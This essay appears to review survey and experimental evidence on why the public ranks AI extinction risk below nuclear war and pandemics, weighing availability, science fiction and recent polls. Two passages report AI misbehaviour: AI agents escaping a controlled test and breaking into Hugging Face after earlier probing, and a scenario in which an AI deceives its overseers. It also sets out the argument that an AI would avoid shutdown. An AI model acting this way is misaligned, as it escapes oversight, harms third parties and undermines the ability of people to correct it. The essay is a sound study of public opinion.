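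The public's estimates of AI risk are high in absolute terms. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is higher than Ord's 1 in 10, even though his estimate also covers collapses that leave survivors. By his standards, people rank AI low because they rate nuclear war and climate change far too high, not because they rate AI too low.

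The 15% figure is shaky, however. Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave a median of 5% for extinction from *all* causes this century, though the risk from all causes should be higher than the risk from AI alone. The surveys' different samples may explain part of the gap, but naming a single cause may also have raised the estimate, as in the studies of unpacking. Most people probably have no settled number in mind.

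Many people may also never have heard why anyone worries about AI. AI got 573 ratings, the fewest of any risk in GovAI's table, perhaps because more people had no opinion about it. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 30% of adults under 30 said they understood the issues surrounding AI "a great deal", compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction (21% against 11%), though the two groups differ in many other ways. Lack of awareness was a more plausible explanation a few years ago. By September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

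Hearing the full argument for AI risk is different from following the news about a slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Afterwards, their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI was 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers had co-written the book. A talk like this also gives people both reasons and a story, so even a large change in opinion wouldn't show which had persuaded them.

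Marketplace reports that the heaviest users of AI in Chapman's survey worried about it less, so more familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily bring more concern. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like technology may both use it more and fear it less.

Distrust could raise or lower AI's rank. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful will discount the warnings, while people who think the companies are reckless will take them more seriously. Zhang and Dafoe asked how far people trusted various organizations to develop AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, GovAI reports averages of 1.56 for university researchers, 1.44 for technology companies and 0.85 for Facebook. These answers measure trust in those who build AI, not in those who warn about it. Survey data on whether people who distrust the warnings rank AI lower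 than others do would be needed to test whether distrust explains AI's low rank.

Feeling powerless would explain why people give AI low priority better than it would explain why they think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely related to worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job loss might be easier to imagine than extinction, or that people might feel more able to do something about them. The results therefore fit both the neglect argument and an explanation based on powerlessness.

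The same poll gives some reason to doubt that people think nothing can be done. An estimated 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, and 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. But supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort, and people may think the government could act but feel that they themselves can't.

### Can people picture an AI catastrophe?

None of these surveys measured how easily people could picture an AI catastrophe, so they can't show whether AI ranks low because such a catastrophe is hard to picture. A better survey would measure how easily each person can imagine each hazard killing most of humanity and how likely they think that is. It would also measure how much they know about the hazard, whether they trust the people warning about it, and whether they think anything can be done. If the neglect argument is right, people who can easily picture an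 AI catastrophe should rate it as more likely than equally well-informed people who can't.

Even that result would leave cause and effect uncertain, since people who already think a danger is likely probably spend more time imagining it. Researchers would have to randomly assign some participants a version of the danger that is easier to picture, as Sherman and colleagues did with the symptoms of their invented disease. They would also have to give everyone the same reasons to think the danger is real, which is difficult because a good scenario partly explains how the danger could happen.

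The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) is running a project from May 2025 to April 2028 that might answer some of these questions. ORI's *The End of the World* calls it the first systematic study of public responses to human extinction and global catastrophic risks, although earlier work by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues also seems to qualify. The project covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, and will use nationally representative surveys, focus groups and experiments with different messages. The researchers plan to relate people's views to cognitive and emotional factors, but the project description doesn't mention how easily people can imagine each risk.

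## Does science fiction make people overrate AI risk?

The neglect argument depends on people being unable to picture an AI catastrophe. Some critics think people picture one too easily because they have seen it in films. Nobody can remember a real AI disaster, so on this view people recall *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors. People then overestimate the chance of something similar, they argue, because the film comes to mind so easily.

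Ed Finn, who directs a center for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the *New York Times* that we worry too much about rogue machines. He also argued that stories about killer robots are dangerous because they influence decisions about how AI should work. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter recount his argument on the website Good Authority. Richards and colleagues similarly called extinction by AI a Hollywood plotline.

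LeCun invoked the film in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, but their main argument had little to do with films. They thought that animals seek dominance because evolution favored it, and that machines, which didn't evolve, need not have that drive. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze LeCun's reasoning in a podcast interview. His reasons there included gradual development and personal AI assistants that would block manipulation by other AI systems. The researchers examined 209 conclusions about existential risk by the podcast's guests and traced the disagreements mainly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. So even if films frighten the public, that probably explains little of the disagreement among experts.

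### Yudkowsky's complaint about films

People who think AI is dangerous complain about these films too. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy named in the title is drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. According to LessWrong, he had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk.

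Yudkowsky thought that people treat science fiction films as if they recorded events on another planet much like Earth, though hardly anyone believes the films themselves. People who had watched the Terminator films did not hide in shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the story. But if someone suggests building a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky caught himself reasoning this way when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a fictional character.

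Writers also choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's remark that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct, although this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots. A novelist also has to pick one sequence of events, while a forecaster can say that the hero has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar.

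He also objected to the question that a film leads people to ask. Suppose AI could turn out in 2^20 (about a million) equally likely ways, and the plot of *The Matrix* is one of them. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 20 bits to single out one future. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is acting as though they already had 18 bits and only four possibilities were left.

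The plot of *The Matrix* deserves almost no weight as a forecast because any one detailed future is very unlikely, but that doesn't mean AI is safe. If there were a million equally likely futures and a tenth of them ended in some kind of catastrophe, the risk would be 10%, even though each future had only a one-in-a-million chance. The existence of a film about a danger isn't evidence for or against that danger.

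### Do films make people more afraid?

Fiction might frighten people, as the overrating argument requires, or it might make the danger look childish, so that they dismiss serious warnings. It might also change which danger they picture, so that they imagine a robot that hates humans rather than a system that competently pursues a goal nobody meant to give it.

In *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), Young and Carpenter tested whether fiction frightens people. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human deciding to. Some versions of the question called the weapons "killer robots" to test whether the name mattered. They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about weapons, and half got it after.

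In the experiment described on Good Authority, neither the name used for the weapons nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. Because the order was an experimental treatment, this is better evidence that fiction affects opinion than a correlation between viewing and opposition would be. However, it applies only to the most devoted viewers, and results for one part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance.

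Carpenter had earlier found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not change support for a campaign to ban them. People's views did respond to information about what the weapons were for. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Few of Young and Carpenter's participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears. Most people's opposition therefore probably came from what they thought about machines deciding to kill.

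Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, looked at a wider range of stories about AI. They surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. The table shows how many had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, how many were concerned about it and how many thought it likely to come true.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
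| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make us prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

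The four best-known ideas were also the four that people thought most likely, as the availability heuristic predicts. But the media probably pay more attention to developments that really are likely, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity was much less closely tied to concern. Only 20% had heard that we might come to prefer AI's company, yet more people were concerned about that than about computers becoming more powerful than us.

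Cave and colleagues called the story about powerful computers "Uprising", but their description of it didn't mention robots, war or anyone dying. The 30% who thought it likely may have meant only that computers would outperform people at many tasks, so their answers aren't evidence that nearly a third of Britons expected the plot of *The Terminator*.

People who remember more films about robots can even be less afraid of robots. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films featuring a robot. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, 160 people named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. Those who remembered more films were less anxious about robots and more willing to use one, apparently even if the robots they remembered were threatening. They felt even more positive about robots that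 looked human or that they had sympathized with, such as the one in *WALL-E*.

A robot that fetches someone's pills is very different from Skynet, so these results don't show that the films make people less worried about extinction. But they are evidence against the idea that any memory of a frightening machine makes people more afraid of machines. Similarly, Paul Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI.

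### Who chooses to watch

Most of this evidence can't separate the effect of films from the tastes of the people who watch them. People who already fear AI may choose films about it, and people who like technology may watch and remember more films about robots. The second possibility might explain Sundar and colleagues' results even if films had no effect.

This could produce a large apparent effect. Suppose that in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 fear AI and 800 don't. Half of those who fear AI watch films about it, compared with a quarter of the rest. Then 100 of the 300 viewers (33%) fear AI, compared with 100 of the 700 non-viewers (14%). Viewers are more than twice as likely to fear AI, even though the films haven't changed anyone's mind.

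Individual anecdotes don't settle whether science fiction makes people overrate AI risk. In the summer of 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. After Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given the president more to worry about. But Biden had been meeting experts on AI for months, so he might well have signed the same order without seeing the film.

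The best test would be to randomly assign people to watch a film about AI or some other film, and ask them about catastrophic risk some weeks later. No one seems to have published such an experiment on any recent film. The films about nuclear war and climate change that researchers have studied had little effect on public opinion as a whole.

### Do films make warnings sound silly?

People who warn about AI have often worried that films make them less believable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had worried for ten years about sounding like "sci fi". After YouGov's April 2023 poll on extinction, it suggested in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* that it might no longer need to worry so much. Elsey and Moss raise the same concern when they suggest that people leave AI out of their answers for fear of looking silly.

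Some interviews support the idea that science fiction makes people overrate AI risk. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed half before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards, and asked everyone to imagine a very good future with AI and a very bad one. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being prompted, though 45 said they didn't like it. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

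Most of the students thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. When they found a film's catastrophe plausible, they usually put it 100 to 200 years away, which would make it seem much less urgent. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns *because* they resemble the plot of a film.

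Science fiction plausibly makes people overrate AI risk, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could give people the same warning from the same expert, with or without a picture from *The Terminator*, and ask how seriously they take it. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often put such pictures next to quite harmless news about AI, so the test would be realistic.

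Young and Carpenter's experiment comes fairly close to such a test. Opposition to autonomous weapons didn't fall when they were called "killer robots", as it should have if the name made the issue sound childish. The name may have frightened some people and amused others, leaving the average unchanged. An autonomous weapon is also easier to take seriously than an AI that might end humanity, because armies already use partly autonomous weapons.

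### The wrong picture of the danger

Films almost always give AI a body. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 156 of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. The researchers worried that this would lead people to fear "gun-toting killer robots" rather than real problems such as biased algorithms. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, but some of the others may also have learned about AI from it. In interviews with students in Budapest, eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it earlier in the interview.

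The two studies also set different tasks. People can describe AI without thinking about the end of the world, but students asked to imagine a terrible future will naturally think of films. The students described wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines and people with nothing left to do. Some just named a film and expected the interviewer to understand. Their good futures were much vaguer and closer to the present, with better health care and robots that did the dishes.

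People who worry about AI catastrophe usually expect that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, doesn't require the system to hate anyone or have a body. Someone who instead pictures a robot army may think we could prevent the danger by not arming robots.

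Many AI experts don't know this argument well either. In Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of 111 experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the least about such concepts were the least concerned. More than a third agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, which instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt. But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms.

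In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of it, or on their other views. Most of the 815 Americans in the study read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. For example, one version of an article said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

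Another 97 participants read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their views changed substantially, and afterwards they described a chatbot in more human-like terms. So seeing AI as dangerous may be part of why people describe it as if it were human, as well as a result of it. The researchers measured only immediate effects, whereas people have been watching films about humanlike robots since childhood.

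### Realistic scenarios

The articles in that experiment were nonfiction, and the best-known recent story about an AI catastrophe is too, in a sense. In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research. In one ending, an AI with its own goals deceives the people overseeing it and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and keeps its systems under control.

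*AI 2027* avoids some of the faults Yudkowsky found in films. Its AI doesn't hate people, human heroes don't save the day in the first ending, and the researchers published separate forecasts that give a range of dates. But the story still has to give one date for each event. Some of the researchers already thought when it was published that these events would probably take longer, and all of them happening as described is far less likely than AI causing a catastrophe in some way. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book has the same problem, because it includes a long story about an invented AI called Sable. They warn readers not to take its details as a prediction, but adding a plausible cause can make people judge an outcome likelier even when it should make them judge it less likely.

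There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on *AI 2027* either. The closest recent evidence is about other dangers. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies in which an AI system helped people imagine personalized scenarios about distant risks. The scenarios raised support for protecting satellites from cyberattacks by 0.54 standard deviations compared with an ordinary written scenario and 0.67 compared with a placebo, which is a larger effect than vivid messages usually have. For science funding, the effects were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one could have been due to chance.

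One possible reason for the difference is that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. If so, a realistic scenario about AI would have changed more minds in 2015 than today, and it would still affect newcomers more than people who know the subject.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at an event at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk was 50% before the event, so many people there were already worried. Afterward, 60% of those with little prior knowledge of the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The newcomers had presumably heard of *The Terminator* long before the event, so something other than the film must have changed their minds.

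### Nuclear war and pandemics have films too

Films may raise people's fear of other catastrophes as well as AI. Nuclear war has *Dr. Strangelove*, *On the Beach* and *Threads*, and pandemics have *Outbreak* and *Contagion*. In YouGov's August 2025 poll of Americans, 55% named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, 26% a pandemic and 16% AI. If films had added five percentage points to each share, removing their effect would leave the order unchanged.

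The overrating argument therefore holds only if films have raised concern about AI *more* than concern about other dangers. They might have, because for a long time people had nothing real to compare with *The Terminator*, whereas someone who has seen *Contagion* has also lived through COVID-19 and can compare the two. Vicsek and Pinter found that the students they interviewed in Budapest after ChatGPT came out relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. If that is generally true, films influenced views of AI most when hardly anyone had used it.

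But even then, films would have raised AI's place in the ranking, so they can't be the reason it is below nuclear war and pandemics. It also isn't obvious that *The Terminator* increased fear of AI more than fear of nuclear war. Skynet kills most of its victims with nuclear missiles, so a viewer who remembers the film has an image of both.

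## Does AI rise in the ranking when its dangers become easier to picture?

If AI ranks low because people can't picture an AI catastrophe, it should rise when they get something to picture. Since late 2022, they have been able to talk to an AI product and have heard warnings from the people who build it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's computers. Pollsters who have repeated the same question over several years can show whether AI rose in the ranking after any of these developments.

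### The jump in 2023

In 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The figure was still only 7% in February 2022, but rose to 17% when YouGov (2023) asked again 15 months later. No other cause on the list had gained. Support for government contingency plans against AI also rose, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 2023 figure was about the same as for meteorites and volcanic eruptions. On both questions, AI remained well behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

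People had no AI catastrophe to recall in 2023. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and the Center for AI Safety had just published its statement on extinction. Both happened between the two British polls, so the rise could have come from the product, the warnings or both. A separate YouGov survey suggests that most people still weren't picturing a catastrophe. When asked for their first thoughts about AI, 17% of Britons gave an apocalyptic answer, while 52% mentioned everyday matters such as jobs.

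The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked people in the United States to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. As in Elsey and Moss's survey, people have to think of AI without seeing it on a list. The share who wrote "AI" or something similar, such as "robots", rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the group's most recent survey.

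With about 300 people in each survey, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the one from 7% to 24%. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and may hear more about AI than other Americans do. The Observatory calls its method rough and puts more weight on the trend than on the latest figure.

AI may have come to mind more often without frightening more people. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, after the Center for AI Safety's statement and months of news coverage, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults. Perhaps the idea of extinction by AI alarmed people when they first heard it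 and then became familiar. Differences between the samples may also explain some of the later drop.

Responses to a broader question also jumped and then leveled off. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. AI became much easier to picture during those years because millions of people began using it at work or at school. But they were picturing a chatbot, and seeing one do everyday tasks like writing a cover letter doesn't make a global catastrophe easier to imagine.

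Concern about definite, local harms did grow. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen 14 points to 70%. And 65% opposed building an AI data center in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, which people can picture without a scenario.

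### Headlines and a lecture

Unlike polls, experiments can show what caused a change in opinion. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarizes the results.

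The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of extinction from AI, as the availability account predicts. But those participants were still much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics of the 2023 warnings had feared, and they found that it doesn't. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, more fear of catastrophe should have left them less concerned about discrimination or lost jobs. However, the experiments compared AI's dangers only with one another, so they can't show whether frightening headlines would make people rank AI above a pandemic or a nuclear war.

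An hour of argument might change people's estimates more than a few headlines would. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience then asked questions. The average estimate of existential risk rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median could not rise from 50% to anything below 70%.

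Before the talk, 93% of this self-selected audience already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise (it reached 96%). There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Still, if newcomers changed their minds because the talk gave them a clear picture of the danger, the same should happen with a less self-selected audience, and someone could test this cheaply.

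### The case for everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues give three reasons for campaigning on everyday harms instead of extinction. First, people avoid thinking about their own deaths and become defensive when reminded of them. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Third, people engage most with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

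Some of its evidence comes from internet searches. After the 2023 statement, few people searched for "AI extinction", and hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025. Searches for regulation then rose as newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and his colleagues explain this partly by availability, because the death of a named teenager with a grieving family is easy to remember. But people look up whatever is in the news, so a rise in searches doesn't show how many of them wanted new laws.

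Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages in October 2025. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. The messages covered six themes, and those about extinction did worst on average. This method shows which messages people prefer but not how much any of them would achieve. The test could produce the same order whether the best and worst messages got 12% and 10% of people to sign a petition or 50% and 1%.

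The results for the other themes only partly fit the concreteness explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, perhaps because people can picture a bomb or an outbreak more easily than an AI takeover. The paper suggests that fear of war at the time may also have helped. Messages about mental health did poorly, even though recent deaths had given people concrete cases to recall. People disliked one of the more vivid messages, a short first-person story in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real, and it pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

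The paper also cites the film *The Day After* as a success in mobilizing the public, and attributes this to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had made nuclear war concrete. But polls taken just before and after the broadcast found hardly any change in opinion, so the film may have done little to mobilize the public.

Trippenbach and one colleague work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that the message fails. But they have an interest in concluding that AI policy needs public campaigns with carefully chosen messages, since some of them run such campaigns. An independent replication that measured behavior, such as whether people signed a real petition, would be more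 convincing.

### A real incident in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a controlled test broke into Hugging Face, and neither company noticed at first, according to The Straits Times. Later reports revealed that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months earlier.

Until then, people who were asked for an example of AI getting out of control could usually offer only a film or a laboratory test. The break-in had a date and a victim, and nobody had told the agents to do it. If concrete examples strongly affect how people rank risks, concern about AI should have risen afterward.

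The table compares answers from autumn 2026 with earlier answers to the same questions. The figures come from Birnbaum, The Straits Times, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| What Americans said | Earlier poll | Autumn 2026 |
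| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (voters only) | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

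The third question is the most relevant, because agents that escape a test are a small example of AI getting out of control. But in early October 2026, about the same share of voters said out-of-control AI could put humankind at risk as 14 months earlier. By comparison, YouGov found that the share of Britons naming nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose 18 points soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

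The question may miss some of the change because it is only about whether AI *could* put humankind at risk. A voter who thought the chance was 2% in 2025 and 20% in 2026 could answer yes both times. It is also unclear how many people had heard of the break-in or understood it. Nobody died, and few people outside the technology industry had any reason to know what Hugging Face was.

Some polls did show concern rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid increase, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of people were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry had grown by September 2026. The later British poll followed a week of warnings about AI, so the break-in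 may not have caused the increase.

### Was it the break-in or the warnings?

Those warnings came from people inside the AI companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development.

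Most of the autumn polls came after both the break-in and the warnings, so a high level of concern could reflect either. The second question in the table can roughly separate them, because Reuters and Ipsos asked it in August, after news of the break-in but before Coxon resigned, and again in a poll that ended on 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose three points between the two polls, to its highest since the question began in March, but with about 1,300 people in the later poll, the rise could easily be chance. So neither the break-in nor the warnings seems to have had a large effect on this measure, although it covers jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe.

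Most Americans had followed the news of these warnings. In a Public First poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France. Across the six, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain.

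The 37% in these figures doesn't show a ten-point rise from Jain's poll before the break-in, in which 27% of American voters thought AI likely to cause extinction, because a risk can be significant without being likely. Most people would call a 10% chance of dying in surgery significant, but few would say they were likely to die. Quinnipiac's most quoted result can't show a rise either. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result for the same question.

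### What people were afraid of

Two polls found that Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, which suggests that the break-in was not uppermost in their minds. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using them to do harm.

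Availability could also explain this preference, because everyone can recall people using a technology to hurt others, while hardly anyone can recall a machine deciding to do so. But availability would have explained the opposite result equally well, with the break-in as the example people recalled. Anyone using availability to predict opinion has to say beforehand which examples people will think of.

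The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% for greater inequality. Human extinction ranked last, at 33%.

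Availability would predict this order, since AI agents had just hacked a company and nobody has seen human extinction. But a careful person might choose the same order, because hacking by AI has already happened, while extinction would require many further things to go wrong. A poll that asked the same questions before July would help distinguish these explanations, because availability predicts that the figure for hacking rose much more than the figure for inequality.

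The break-in doesn't explain the political differences as well. As the table shows, liberals became much more concerned about AI ending humanity between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives' views hardly changed. Pew's surveys suggest that much of this gap opened before July. In the three years to June 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63%, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than extinction, but the change among liberals was about the same size on both questions.

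Liberals and conservatives heard about the same products and warnings, though often from different news outlets. They also heard President Trump promote AI and dismiss fears of extinction. As with COVID-19, people seem to have interpreted the same events differently depending on whom they trusted.

### Has AI overtaken the other catastrophes?

Even a sharp rise in concern about AI wouldn't show that AI had moved up the ranking, because concern about other hazards may have risen too. For example, US military operations in Iran in 2026 could have made nuclear war seem more likely. No published poll conducted since July 2026 seems to rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as threats to humanity.

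AI did rank high in two broader surveys earlier in the year. In Chapman University's survey of American fears, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. But as Marketplace notes, Chapman collected the data in the spring, so the break-in can't have influenced the answers.

The other survey asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described AI "taking control" as a source of anxiety, so some could apparently picture a loss of control before any agents broke into Hugging Face. Answers varied greatly by country, with North Americans the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society and Nigerians the most optimistic.

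The last American poll to compare AI directly with the other catastrophes was YouGov's in August 2025. It put AI ten points behind a pandemic and 39 behind nuclear war. If nothing else changed, a gain as large as the one in Britain in 2023 would bring AI level with pandemics and leave it far below nuclear war. Repeating that question now would test the effect of the break-in and the warnings much better than any of the autumn polls.

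## Does a bias in the ranking show what the right ranking is?

A new poll would show where the public ranks AI, but not where AI should rank. People on both sides try to settle that question by explaining how the public came to its views. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an attempt to discredit a belief by showing where it came from.

The neglect argument, step by step, is:

1. People rank nuclear war above AI because they can picture a nuclear war more easily.
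2. How easily people can picture a hazard has no bearing on how dangerous it is.
3. Therefore AI should rank higher than it does.

The overrating argument has the same structure:

1. People fear AI because films have given them images of it.
2. Films aren't evidence of what AI will do.
3. Therefore AI should rank lower than it does.

Even if the premises are true, neither conclusion follows. A man might worry about his brakes because he watched a film about a car crash last night. The film gives him no reason to think his brakes are worn, but they may be worn anyway. He has to have someone look at them to find out.

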